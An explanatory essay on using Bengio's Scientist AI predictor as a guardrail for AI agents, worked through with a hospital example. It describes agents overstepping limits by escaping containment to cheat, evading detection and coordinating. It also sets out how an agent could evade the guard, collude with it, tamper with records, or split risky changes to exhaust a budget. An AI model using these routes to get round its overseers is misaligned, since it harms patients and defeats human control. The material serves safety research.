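# Evasion and collusion between an AI agent and the predictor that guards it

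## What the predictor does, and two ways a harmful action could be approved

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may write and run code, send messages, place orders or change the settings of other software, often without a person checking each step. One way to make an agent safer is to have a second AI model, the predictor, estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm before the agent takes it. A simple rule, the guardrail, then blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

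Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, has proposed such a predictor under the name Scientist AI. Its reliability depends on what an agent could get past it. The agent might find harmful actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, or the two might end up working together, which is a greater worry if developers make both from the same underlying model. Recent incidents give some reason to take these risks seriously, though they are evidence about agents and not about predictors. Bengio's September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified.

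### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). They argued that people could have much of the benefit of advanced AI from a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. Guarding agents was one of three uses they foresaw, along with helping human scientists and helping to build more capable AI safely.

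The proposal contains two plans for building the guard. In the short term, the researchers would take an existing large language model and train it further to estimate risks. In the long term, they would train a new model from scratch, because a model that has learned by imitating human writing may have taken on human-like goals. Companies also build today's agents from language models, so under the short-term plan an agent and its guard could well share a base model, the pretrained model from which developers make a more specialised system.

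Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. The broadcaster TRT World put its initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a book excerpt published in November 2026, gives $40 million. Neither names the currency, and the difference is about what one would expect if the first figure were in US dollars and the second in Canadian. In July 2026 LawZero released a paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues, partly by proof, that under stated assumptions training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that works toward harm. In September, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, LawZero secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing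 capacity in Canada.

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so there is no deployment record to judge the guardrail by yet.

### One action, from proposal to verdict

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to shorten the waiting time for outpatient appointments. The agent proposes changing the scheduling software so that if a patient has not confirmed an appointment within 48 hours of a reminder, the slot goes to the next person on the waiting list. This would fill slots that now go unused, but a patient on a risky drug who never saw the reminder could lose a blood test.

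The agent cannot make the change directly. Its request goes first to the scaffold, the ordinary program code that sends questions to the predictor and acts on the answers. The scaffold puts together a question: given what is known about this hospital and its software, how likely is this change to lead to serious harm to a patient? The predictor returns a probability. The guardrail, part of the scaffold, compares that probability with a threshold, say 1 percent. If the probability is lower, the scaffold lets the change through; otherwise the old schedule stays in force. The verdict is the estimate for this one action together with the decision to allow or block it.

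In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the system produces the number in two steps. First it lists plausible readings of the safety rule. For example, "serious harm" might cover only injury, or it might also cover a cancer diagnosis that comes two months late. The system then estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of these readings. An action that is dangerous under one sufficiently plausible reading can therefore be rejected even if it is harmless under the others.

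The same caution applies to competing explanations of the facts. Imagine that the hospital's records fit two accounts of unconfirmed appointments equally well. On the first account, patients who do not confirm no longer need the appointment, and the chance of serious harm from the change is 0.2 percent. On the second, many of them never received the reminder, and the chance is 8 percent. The predictor is supposed to average over the two, weighting each by how well the evidence supports it:

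P_n(harm | change) = 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.041

The guardrail blocks the change at 4.1 percent. A model that used only the first account would have returned 0.2 percent, and the guardrail would have approved the change. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training methods permit this, because a network that puts all its probability on one good account scores as well as a network that spreads it over several.

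P_n is the honest posterior, the set of probabilities obtained by starting from a fixed prior and updating on a fixed dataset of n observations with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for questions about hospitals, because there are far too many possible explanations. The predictor is a neural network trained to move its estimates, Q, toward P_n. Q can still differ from P_n because training was imperfect, and P_n can itself be wrong about the hospital because the dataset lacked something important.

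Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a guarded agent needs a conservative default to fall back on when the guardrail blocks its proposal. The hospital has one, since yesterday's schedule still works. A default would be harder to find for an agent in the middle of adjusting a ventilator.

### How a prediction differs from an action

The predictor's number determines whether the software changes, so it affects the world, as the agent's request does. A prediction differs from an action in the reason for the output. A model that returns 4.1 percent because the evidence supports that number is making a prediction. Returning 0.2 percent to get the change approved would be an action, even though it would look like any other number in the log.

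In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe agency as depending on three things that come in degrees: the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the world to another. Their example is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. If its training rewards only accurate probabilities, it has no preference, but if someone gives one class double weight for no reason in the evidence, it has one. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few actions open to it, since it can only return probabilities, and if the design works, it would have no preferences.

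Much therefore depends on how developers train the predictor. Suppose a vendor made ten versions, tried each in a hospital, and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints about blocked requests. This selection would favour low estimates because they lead to fewer complaints, even if nobody told the predictor to give them. The 2026 paper rules this out by requiring consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in the outcome.

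A second design choice, called contextualization, changes the text that the predictor learns from. If the software vendor's brochure states that unconfirmed patients almost never turn up, the dataset records this as "the vendor claimed that unconfirmed patients almost never turn up", and the claim itself remains a hypothesis for the predictor to assess. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that this lets the system learn from human writing by trying to explain it, without adopting the writers' goals and biases as facts.

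In this design, the scaffold contains the preferences about outcomes, including the threshold and the definition of harm, in code that the hospital can read and audit. The 2025 proposal warns that a different scaffold could turn the same predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone with a certain goal would do next and then carrying out the answer.

### Evasion, collusion and correlated error

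Now suppose the predictor's estimate was 0.2 percent and the guardrail allowed the change. Three months later, the hospital finds that several patients have missed urgent tests and come to serious harm. This is a missed harm, a harmful action that the guardrail allows. The log contains a request, a low estimate and an approval. At least three different sequences of events could have produced it.

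In the first, neither model has any bad intent. Both learned from text in which unconfirmed appointments are mostly a nuisance caused by forgetful patients, and neither learned that this hospital's reminders often fail to reach people who do not speak the local language. The agent proposed the change because it seemed useful, and the predictor approved it for much the same reason. This is correlated error, which means that two models tend to be wrong on the same cases, whatever the cause. Searching the agent for hidden motives would find nothing, so the hospital needs information from another source. It could try the change in one clinic first, ask the nurses who telephone patients, or add a predictor that learned from different data.

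In the second history, the agent's goal is to lower the average waiting time, which falls when patients drop out of the queue. The agent searches through many possible changes to the software and submits one whose harm the predictor underestimates. This is evasion, meaning that the agent gets a harmful action allowed because the predictor misjudges it, without the predictor's cooperation. The predictor may be making the same mistake as before, but here the mistake is why this change, out of all the possible ones, reached the guardrail. Correcting the mistake has limited benefit because the agent can find another. The hospital has to either limit the search, for instance by restricting how many versions the agent may submit and how much it learns about the estimates, or make the predictor accurate on the unusual cases that a search would find.

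Bengio's answer to evasion is to require that the guard be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards" (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), so that the agent cannot easily get around it, and to give the predictor extra time to reason about difficult cases. He repeated the capability requirement when he launched LawZero, according to TRT World. The easiest way to meet it may be to build the guard from the same base model as the agent, but that makes correlated errors likely.

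In the third history, the predictor has what it needs to arrive at 4.1 percent but returns 0.2 percent. This is collusion, meaning that the predictor's verdicts favour the agent's harmful plan because of a goal or policy that serves that plan. The two systems need not have exchanged a message. According to the 2025 proposal, collusion can arise without anyone programming it, because two capable systems can each reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense. Bengio and colleagues single out copies of the same system as an especially important case, since copies are likely to share their goals. More data about reminders would not help the hospital, because the predictor does not lack knowledge. The remedy depends on how developers trained the predictor, what they made it from, and whether another predictor without that goal or policy can replace it.

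A hospital that misidentifies why a harmful action was approved will apply the wrong fix. If it mistakes collusion for ignorance, it will give the predictor more records and keep getting low estimates of harm. If it mistakes a correlated error for collusion, it may replace an honest predictor with another that learned from the same text and makes the same mistake.

To tell the cases apart, it helps to imagine a human administrator who knows nothing about the agent submitting the same change. With a correlated error, the estimate would be just as low, and the administrator might well have thought of the change unprompted. With evasion, the estimate would also be as low, but an administrator would have been unlikely to come up with that particular version. With collusion, the estimate may rise if the predictor's policy is to favour the agent's requests and it can detect that this one did not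 come from the agent. An unchanged estimate would not rule out collusion, because the policy might be to favour the change itself, whoever submits it.

### The claim about motive

The central claim for Scientist AI as a guard concerns the third history. Collusion requires the predictor to have a goal or policy that serves the agent's plan. If training never gives the predictor a stake in what happens after it answers, it has no motive to help the agent, however capable the agent is and whatever it could offer. The claim is attractive because it does not depend on detecting collusion as it happens. It does depend on training leaving the predictor without goals, and on nothing else in the predictor having the same effect as a goal.

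Even if the claim is entirely right, an agent could still evade a predictor that has no aim of causing harm. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues explicitly leaves out both harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes and queries designed to mislead the predictor. They expect scattered mistakes to be less dangerous than coordinated ones, which is reasonable as long as chance decides which mistakes matter. But an agent that searches for approved actions can select the mistakes that are useful to it and exploit them in a coordinated way.

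## Setting the harm question and the blocking threshold

Before the guardrail can block anything, someone at the hospital has to decide which event counts as harm, what happens when a request fails, how much added risk is too much, and how to count risks that build up over many requests. A bad choice on any of these can let harm through even if all the predictor's estimates are correct.

### Naming the harmful event

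In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write the harmful event as H, a statement about the world that will turn out true or false. They leave the choice of H to people because it is a value judgement. The designers can phrase H in ordinary language because the predictor allows for more than one reading.

The paper concedes that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It argues that H does not have to be perfect, since H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is a fair answer for the predictor, because nothing trains it to bring H about. But the agent's proposals have to get past H, and an agent that keeps proposing until something passes will tend to arrive at harms that H leaves out.

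The size of the harm in H also matters. One of the paper's examples is a mental-health chatbot, with H defined as severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy users. Suppose N is 100, and about 50 users a year would come to such harm anyway, independently of one another. The chatbot then proposes a reply that adds one percentage point to one user's chance of severe harm. This multiplies the odds of H (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by only about 1.01, so almost any guardrail would let the reply through. If H is instead defined as severe harm to that particular user, whose chance of it was 0.1 percent before the reply, the same reply multiplies the odds by about 11.

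Bengio and colleagues choose large events because their safety proof covers harms that take many coordinated errors to bring about. But a guardrail that judges one action at a time needs events that one action can noticeably affect. The hospital can cover both kinds of event by asking about several events for each request. Bengio and colleagues suggest something similar in their 2025 proposal, where the guardrail computes the probabilities of "various harms" and compares them with people's risk tolerances.

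### Choosing the default

The 2026 rule measures how much harm an output adds compared with withholding it. Bengio and colleagues wrote it for a predictor that either releases a prediction or abstains, and they assume that abstaining leads to inaction, which is the cautious outcome. For an agent, the proposed action replaces the released prediction, and a default action or policy replaces abstaining.

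Theoretical work often makes the default harmless by definition. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies a learner for which a single action can do irreparable damage, and lets it abstain for a reward that is always zero. Few real defaults are harmless. The hospital's old schedule is a safe fallback in that everybody knows how it behaves, but it leaves slots empty while patients wait, and some of those patients get worse.

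The hospital also compares each of the agent's proposals with the default, so the more dangerous the default is, the more dangerous an action can be without looking much worse. The hospital therefore needs to estimate the default's own risk and, if it is high, should call a person rather than let the agent take more risks. An agent could also create this situation itself by first getting the hospital to depend on it. Stopping would then be dangerous, and the agent's later proposals would face an easier test.

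### Comparing log-odds

The rule works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a probability p, this is logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Leaving aside how the paper handles verdicts that change what they predict, the calculation is:

rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))

The guardrail withholds the output if the rise is at least α, the blocking threshold. c is the context that the scaffold supplies, and Q is the predictor's estimate. The "do" marks an intervention, so the predictor has to estimate what would happen if the scaffold released the output, rather than what one would infer from learning that it had. News that a careful hospital approved a change is some evidence that the change is safe, but this evidence must not influence the decision whether to approve it.

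With α = 0.5, the guardrail blocks an action that raises the probability of H from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, because the log-odds rise by 1.10, from −6.91 to −5.81. It allows an action that raises the probability from 20 percent to 21 percent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.06. Yet the allowed action adds one percentage point of risk, five times as much as the blocked one. If H is a death, a hospital that took the allowed action in 500 similar cases would expect five extra deaths, compared with one if it took the blocked action.

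The reason is that a fixed rise in log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which for α = 0.5 is about 1.65. The permitted increase in probability therefore depends heavily on the starting point:

| Probability of H under the default | Probability at which the guardrail blocks (α = 0.5) | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.165% | 0.065 |
| 1% | 1.64% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 |
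| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |

Measuring the rise in log-odds is sensible for rare catastrophes. The first step of a plan to disable a hospital's backups might raise the probability of disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand. That step would fall below an absolute threshold of 1 percent, but it raises the log-odds by 4.6. Comparing the two probabilities also cancels some estimation errors, because a predictor that underestimated both small probabilities by the same factor would still get the rise in log-odds about right.

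For common harms, the log-odds rule is too lenient. On an intensive care ward, where the default may well carry a risk of 20 percent, it would allow almost any single action that added less than nine percentage points. An absolute threshold is too strict there. At 1 percent, it would block every action on the ward, including a treatment that cut the risk from 20 percent to 15 percent.

The two measures give different results for the scheduling request from the hospital example. With an absolute threshold of 1 percent, the guardrail blocked it at 4.1 percent. Suppose now that 4.1 percent is the probability that some outpatient comes to serious harm if the change goes through. If the old schedule carries a 1 percent risk of the same event, the log-odds rise by 1.44 and the guardrail still blocks the change. If the old schedule carries a 3 percent risk because of long waits, the log-odds rise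 by 0.32 and the change passes. Someone who cares about the number of people harmed could limit the rise in both log-odds and percentage points. With limits of 0.5 in log-odds and 0.5 percentage points, the guardrail would block both a move from 0.1 to 0.3 percent and a move from 20 to 21 percent.

Very small probabilities also need a floor. Without one, a change from one in a billion to three in a billion counts as much as a change from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The 2026 paper clips probabilities to between ε and 1 − ε before taking log-odds, mainly to avoid infinite values. With ε at one in a million, the first change would not affect the guardrail, but neither would a thousandfold increase from one in a billion to one in a million. Anyone worried about an extreme event therefore has to set ε well below the risk they would accept.

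The paper recommends no value for α. It advises designers to choose α conservatively to leave room for errors in the estimate, so α should be lower than the rise they would actually accept.

### Judging by the most pessimistic plausible theory

Both kinds of threshold use an average over theories, so they go wrong when the theory that predicts the harm has a low probability. Suppose the hospital's records now favour the first explanation for unconfirmed appointments (a 0.2 percent chance of serious harm) over the second (8 percent) by 95 to 5. The average is 0.59 percent, so an absolute threshold of 1 percent would allow the change, even though patients would face an 8 percent risk if the second explanation is true.

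*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an action by the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible. If one of the theories under consideration is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the correct one. It is difficult to decide which theories are plausible enough to count, and the paper gives two ways to decide, depending on the data.

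The simpler answer applies when the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each observation comes from the same unchanging process and none affects the next. The guardrail scores each theory by multiplying its posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then adopts the harm estimate of the theory with the highest score. At the hospital, the scores are 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019 and 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.0040. The second theory has the higher score, so the guardrail adopts its harm estimate of 8 percent and blocks the change.

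Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough i.i.d. observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. By then the true theory has a higher posterior probability than any other, so another theory can get the highest score only by predicting more harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, and the method can fail before that number is reached. If the records had favoured the first explanation by 99 to 1, the scores would have been 0.0020 and 0.0008, and the estimate would have dropped to 0.2 percent.

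An agent's data are rarely i.i.d. anyway, because its earlier actions change what happens later. If the hospital's agent fills the slots of unconfirmed patients, the next month's records describe a different set of patients. For this case the paper sorts the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if it holds at least a share β of the combined probability of itself and everything above it in the list. (The paper calls this cut-off alpha, but it has nothing to do with the blocking threshold α.) The estimate is then the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain:

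P(H | action, true theory) ≤ max over kept theories of P(H | action, theory)

If β is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the inequality holds for all actions and all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the true theory generates the evidence, so the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ.

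This result is much stronger because it needs no waiting period and allows the world to change, but it also requires a great deal of caution. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the hospital wants the bound to hold with 95 percent probability, β must be below 5 in 100 million. A theory with a posterior probability of one in ten million could then still block an action.

Both results require the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. The paper uses a fair coin to show what can happen otherwise. The learner considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses come in, its belief keeps swinging between the two, and it becomes almost certain of each wrong theory infinitely often. If the two theories disagreed about whether an action was harmful, the verdict would swing too.

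The 2026 paper meets the requirement with a set of theories that includes any causal model that can be written as a computer program, with a prior that falls exponentially as the program gets longer. It is hard to object that such a set leaves out the truth. But a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, would start with a prior of roughly 10^−30, and under the 2024 bound β would have to be smaller still. A realistic model of a hospital would be far longer. With so low a cut-off, some surviving theory will probably predict disaster from almost any action, including harmless ones. The 2024 paper lists this overcaution first among its open problems and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help contain it.

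The experiment in the 2024 paper shows the same trade-off at a small scale. Bengio and colleagues used a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. There were ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determined which features earned rewards. The agent started with equal belief in all 1,024 possible rules and updated its beliefs after every reward. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding options were therefore also the most dangerous, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 of them to compare several guardrails at different absolute thresholds, written C.

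With a guardrail that averaged over the rules, the agent never died when C was small, but died many times when C was larger. The results of the pessimistic guardrail for changing data depended strongly on β. It rarely blocked anything when β was close to 1, and the agent often died; when β was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. In between, it did about as well as plain averaging, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The pessimistic guardrail for i.i.d. data, used here although the data were not i.i.d., was about as cautious as the guardrail for changing data was at low β.

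The experiment thus gives no clear reason to prefer pessimism at moderate settings. Since every rule had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee once β is above about 0.001. In a separate test without blocking, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees when β was large, but this came from the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail's estimate at large β was usually too low. The conditions were also favourable, because the true rule was always on the list and, as Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the toy settings allow an exact Bayesian calculation.

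Pessimism has one advantage over averaging when an agent looks for gaps in the guardrail. A harmful action can get past an averaging guardrail if the theories that predict the harm carry little weight, but it can get past a pessimistic one only if it counts as safe under every surviving theory.

A low β may also help against an agent that tampers with the evidence. The hospital's data contain recorded harm. As long as the recording works, a theory that predicts what the records will say makes the same predictions as a theory that predicts what happens to patients, so no amount of data can separate them. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory about the records, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues show that with a low enough β, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories for as long as the records are sound. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering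 if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

### How harm accumulates over permitted steps

In the bandit experiment, the researchers gave one guardrail the true rule, so its probabilities were exact. It had almost no deaths at small values of C, but its death rate was high at C = 0.1. If each action carries a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 percent. At the hospital's threshold of 1 percent, the chance of at least one serious harm is still 63 percent after 100 independent changes that each carry a 1 percent risk.

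A limit on log-odds has the same problem. Suppose α = 0.1, so no single release may raise the odds of H by more than about 10 percent. If an agent makes 100 requests that each raise the log-odds by 0.09, all of them pass. If the rises simply add, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100 and turns a risk of one in a million into about 0.8 percent. Another 100 such requests would take the risk to over 98 percent, and an agent that works without breaks could submit all 200 in an afternoon.

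All of this can happen even when every estimate is accurate and every verdict follows the rule, because the rule doesn't account for the total. It is therefore neither evasion, as defined earlier, nor collusion.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, for the deployment as a whole. It caps the rise in the log-odds of H from running the guarded system, compared with a system that withholds every output:

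logit P_n(H | do(guarded system)) − logit P_n(H | do(always withhold)) ≤ A_safe

While α applies to the predictor's own estimate Q for one release, A_safe applies to the honest posterior P_n for the entire run. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, so A_safe is a standard for the safety argument, not a check the scaffold can perform. Designers choose A_safe based on their values. Lowering it reduces the risk they accept but also makes more of the possible predictors count as dangerous, which may weaken the paper's guarantee that training avoids them.

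According to the paper, a strict α does not ensure that the guarded system as a whole stays within A_safe. Even if the predictor matched P_n perfectly, many acceptable releases could combine into an unacceptable total. The safety argument needs a separate condition, that the guarded system stays within A_safe under P_n, and designers have to check or assume this for each H and each deployment. They also have to establish how the rises from single releases relate to the rise for the whole run, because simply adding them may be wrong.

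Suppose the hospital reminds patients by text message and by telephone, and both methods reach exactly the same people. The agent asks to stop the text messages. This does not change the risk, because the calls still reach everyone the messages did. The agent also asks to stop the calls. If the scaffold assesses this request without mentioning the first, the assessed risk again does not change. Together, however, the two changes greatly increase the risk, because they leave every patient without a reminder.

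Here the remedy is to include the first request in the context for the second. The 2026 paper makes the history of past queries an optional part of the context. When the predictor guards an agent, this history should be compulsory, and it should also cover pending requests and requests from other agents working on the same systems. The scaffold has to keep this record because the predictor is designed to have no memory between queries, which is meant to make it harder for a predictor to pursue a plan over many answers.

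History alone does not stop small rises from slowly accumulating. If the scaffold compares each request with doing nothing from now on, the baseline already includes the harm from earlier steps, so the agent starts afresh each time. The hospital needs a way to divide A_safe among the steps. For deployments of limited length, Bengio and colleagues mention a fixed limit for each release and a risk budget that the system updates as it goes, but leave the details to future work.

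Suppose the hospital accepts at most a doubling of the odds of H over 100 requests. That makes A_safe about 0.69. If the increases from each request add up, a fixed limit would allow 0.0069 per request, far below the α = 0.1 of the earlier example. The fixed limit is simple to audit, and one request cannot use up another's allowance. But most of the total allowance would go unused, because routine changes such as moving a single appointment add almost nothing. A useful change to the reminder system might need 0.3 and would never pass. If the baseline risk were one in a million, the predictor would also have to distinguish it from 1.007 in a million.

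With a running budget, the scaffold starts with 0.69 and subtracts the estimated rise of each request it allows. Ninety routine changes at 0.001 each would use 0.09, and the reminder change at 0.3 would still fit. But the agent could also use nearly all of the budget on one dangerous step, so a sensible budget would also cap each request. The order of requests also matters. If the agent has used up the budget by Thursday, the guardrail will block a helpful change on Friday unless its estimated rise is zero.

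The budget also has to run out at some point. In a deployment with no end date, a fixed limit per step does not cap the total. Shrinking the limit, for example by halving it at every step, does cap the total but soon blocks nearly everything. Restoring the budget each month or for each new task keeps the agent useful, but a harmful plan can then continue across the resets, and an agent that can start new tasks can give itself new budgets. If a hospital resets the budget, a person should decide when, after reviewing what the agent did under the previous one.

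## Finding where the predictor's estimate can be wrong

A hospital can word the harm question well, choose a sensible threshold and keep a strict risk budget, and still approve a harmful action because the predictor's estimate is too low. The data may lack something important. The predictor may not have worked out what the data imply. Or the words of the harm question may mean something different to the model than they do to people. Each error needs its own check, so it helps to write them as separate terms:

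P*(H_people) − Q(H_model) =
[P*(H_people) − P*(H_model)] (meaning)
\+ [P*(H_model) − P_n(H_model)] (data)
\+ [P_n(H_model) − Q(H_model)] (computation)

P* stands for the true probabilities, H_people for the harm that people have in mind, and H_model for the event that the model takes the words to describe. The middle terms cancel, so the sum is exact. The errors can have opposite signs, so a predictor that overestimates harm for one reason and underestimates it for another may look accurate until someone corrects one of them.

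### Missing data

Suppose the agent proposes restarting the infusion pump server at 2 a.m. instead of 4 a.m. to avoid the backups. At 2 a.m. the nurses on the children's ward adjust doses, and a pump that loses its connection during an adjustment goes back to the old dose. Nobody has written this down, because a restart has never coincided with an adjustment. The true chance of serious harm is 5 percent, but a correctly computed posterior gives 0.3 percent, so a predictor that matched it exactly would approve the restart.

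Better training would not help here. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper measures danger by P_n, and Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not establish whether P_n accounts for the relevant hazards. They require the dataset to become more informative about the true causes as it grows, and they assume that future events follow mechanisms already at work in the past. The pump fault meets the second condition because it already existed. But the hospital has a finite dataset and the restart is tonight. Even if the true theory is among those the predictor averages over, it may have little weight until something goes wrong, especially if the prior gives little weight to faults nobody has reported.

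### Too little computation

Suppose the hospital's prescribing software has 4,000 rules that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and the agent proposes deleting 60 of them as duplicates. One of the 60 is not a duplicate, because the rule that seems to cover the same two drugs applies only if the patient's kidney function is on record. All the rules are in the dataset, so the honest posterior probability of serious harm is 7 percent. The predictor has not compared the rules closely enough and returns 0.2 percent.

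The 2026 paper defines this kind of overconfidence exactly. For a small number ρ, a query counts as a failure if Q is below ρ/2 while P_n is above ρ. A matching condition covers probabilities near 1. With ρ = 0.02, a failure is a case where the predictor gives less than 1 percent, so the hospital's guardrail approves the action, but the honest posterior is above 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such queries goes to zero as training continues. However, the proof assumes that Q converges to P_n on the questions that come up in deployment, which is already most of the conclusion. A small share of failures also doesn't guarantee that a particular request isn't one of them. If one request in 10,000 is a failure, a hospital with 50,000 requests a year will have about five, and more if the agent looks for them.

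To reduce the error, the design includes an Explainer, a trained component that proposes statements relevant to the question. The predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true and averages its answer over several sets of them. For the deleted rules, a useful statement would be that the remaining rule depends on a kidney test. The hospital could also leave a margin, blocking at 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent, if it knew that Q was always within 0.4 percentage points of P_n. But the paper leaves measuring that distance to future work. A margin of 0.4 points would also block everything if the acceptable risk were one in a million.

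This kind of error can sometimes be detected, because a poor approximation of P_n may break the rules of probability, which P_n itself obeys. If the predictor gives 0.2 percent for serious harm to any patient and 3 percent for serious harm to a patient with kidney disease, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

### Words that mean something else to the model

Nurses telephone patients a week after they go home to ask how they are. The agent proposes stopping the calls to save time. Nurses discover most complications through these calls, so without them some patients would get treatment too late, and fewer complications would enter the records. The true chance of serious harm is 4 percent, but the chance that the records will show it is only 0.3 percent. If the model has learned to use "serious harm to a patient" to mean harm that appears in the records, it returns 0.3 percent instead of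 4 percent.

The previous section described two theories, one about patients and one about records, that no amount of data could separate. Here the model may have an accurate theory of both patients and records, but the harm question still refers to the records.

After an incident, the hospital can often identify the error by asking the predictor again with one thing changed. If adding the fact about the pumps to the context makes the estimate jump to 5 percent, the error came from missing data. If the estimate for the deleted rules rises when the predictor gets more computing time, the error came from too little computation. If neither new facts nor more time changes the estimate for the telephone calls, the hospital can ask the predictor whether a doctor who examined every patient would find serious harm. A much higher estimate points to the wording of the original question. The results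 can be ambiguous, since a new wording may also work as a hint. The tests are much weaker before an incident, because someone has to suspect the missing fact or the misunderstanding to test for it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the general form of the meaning problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model learns to predict what the vault's cameras will show, and a planner uses the predictions to find actions after which the diamond still appears to be there. Some of these actions work by tampering with the cameras.

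To predict the footage well, the model may have to keep track of where the diamond really is. This knowledge is latent, meaning it is inside the model but not in its output. The developers train a reporter, an additional component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can reward correct answers only when people can tell what happened, and two very different reporters do equally well in those cases. A "direct translator" answers from the model's latent knowledge. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the cameras would believe. If a thief has left a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

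More cameras would make tampering harder, and ARC thinks it sensible to have many, but they might not stop a sufficiently sophisticated system. ARC considers it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes cases that look the same on camera, but a reporter could also earn that reward by answering partly at random. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the problem is particularly hard when the model's concepts do not match people's. If a model described patients by thousands of quantities with no counterpart in medicine, it could be very hard to say which combinations amount to serious harm.

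Scientist AI has a partial answer. Contextualization gives the predictor separate statements for "the ward recorded no complications" and "there were no complications". Whenever a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the statements it proposes, and the predictor must give it a probability. The probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that the nurses' calls uncover most complications, and a probability of 0.05 to serious harm if that statement is true and the calls stop. Its overall probability of serious harm if the calls stop must then be at least 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so a verdict of 0.003 would contradict its other estimates. Training penalises such contradictions, and an auditor can read the statements.

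But the check works only if "harm" means the same to the model as to the auditor. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should, because the meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and reports from many sources. A hidden second meaning would make the data harder to compress. This is convincing for a statement such as "the patient died", which many independent sources confirm or contradict. It is less convincing for harms that people rarely discover, because the data contain little evidence against reading "harm" as "recorded harm". The paper treats adequate understanding of language as an assumption that developers should test. For example, they could reword or translate a question and check that the answer stays the same, or compare the model's answer about a fact with its answer about what people claim.

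Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem. A model could have beliefs in its internal representations that it cannot express as statements, and the Explainer would never bring these out. They say their safety argument does not need a full solution because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors. But a single misreading of "harm" would lower the estimate for every action whose harm goes unrecorded, even without a plan to coordinate the errors. They accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous but argue that it should be rare.

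Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, are more pessimistic about training. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback on answers about sunshine cannot depend on whether the sun shone. The paper proves that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty, even if all the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. (Ward is also an author of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues.)

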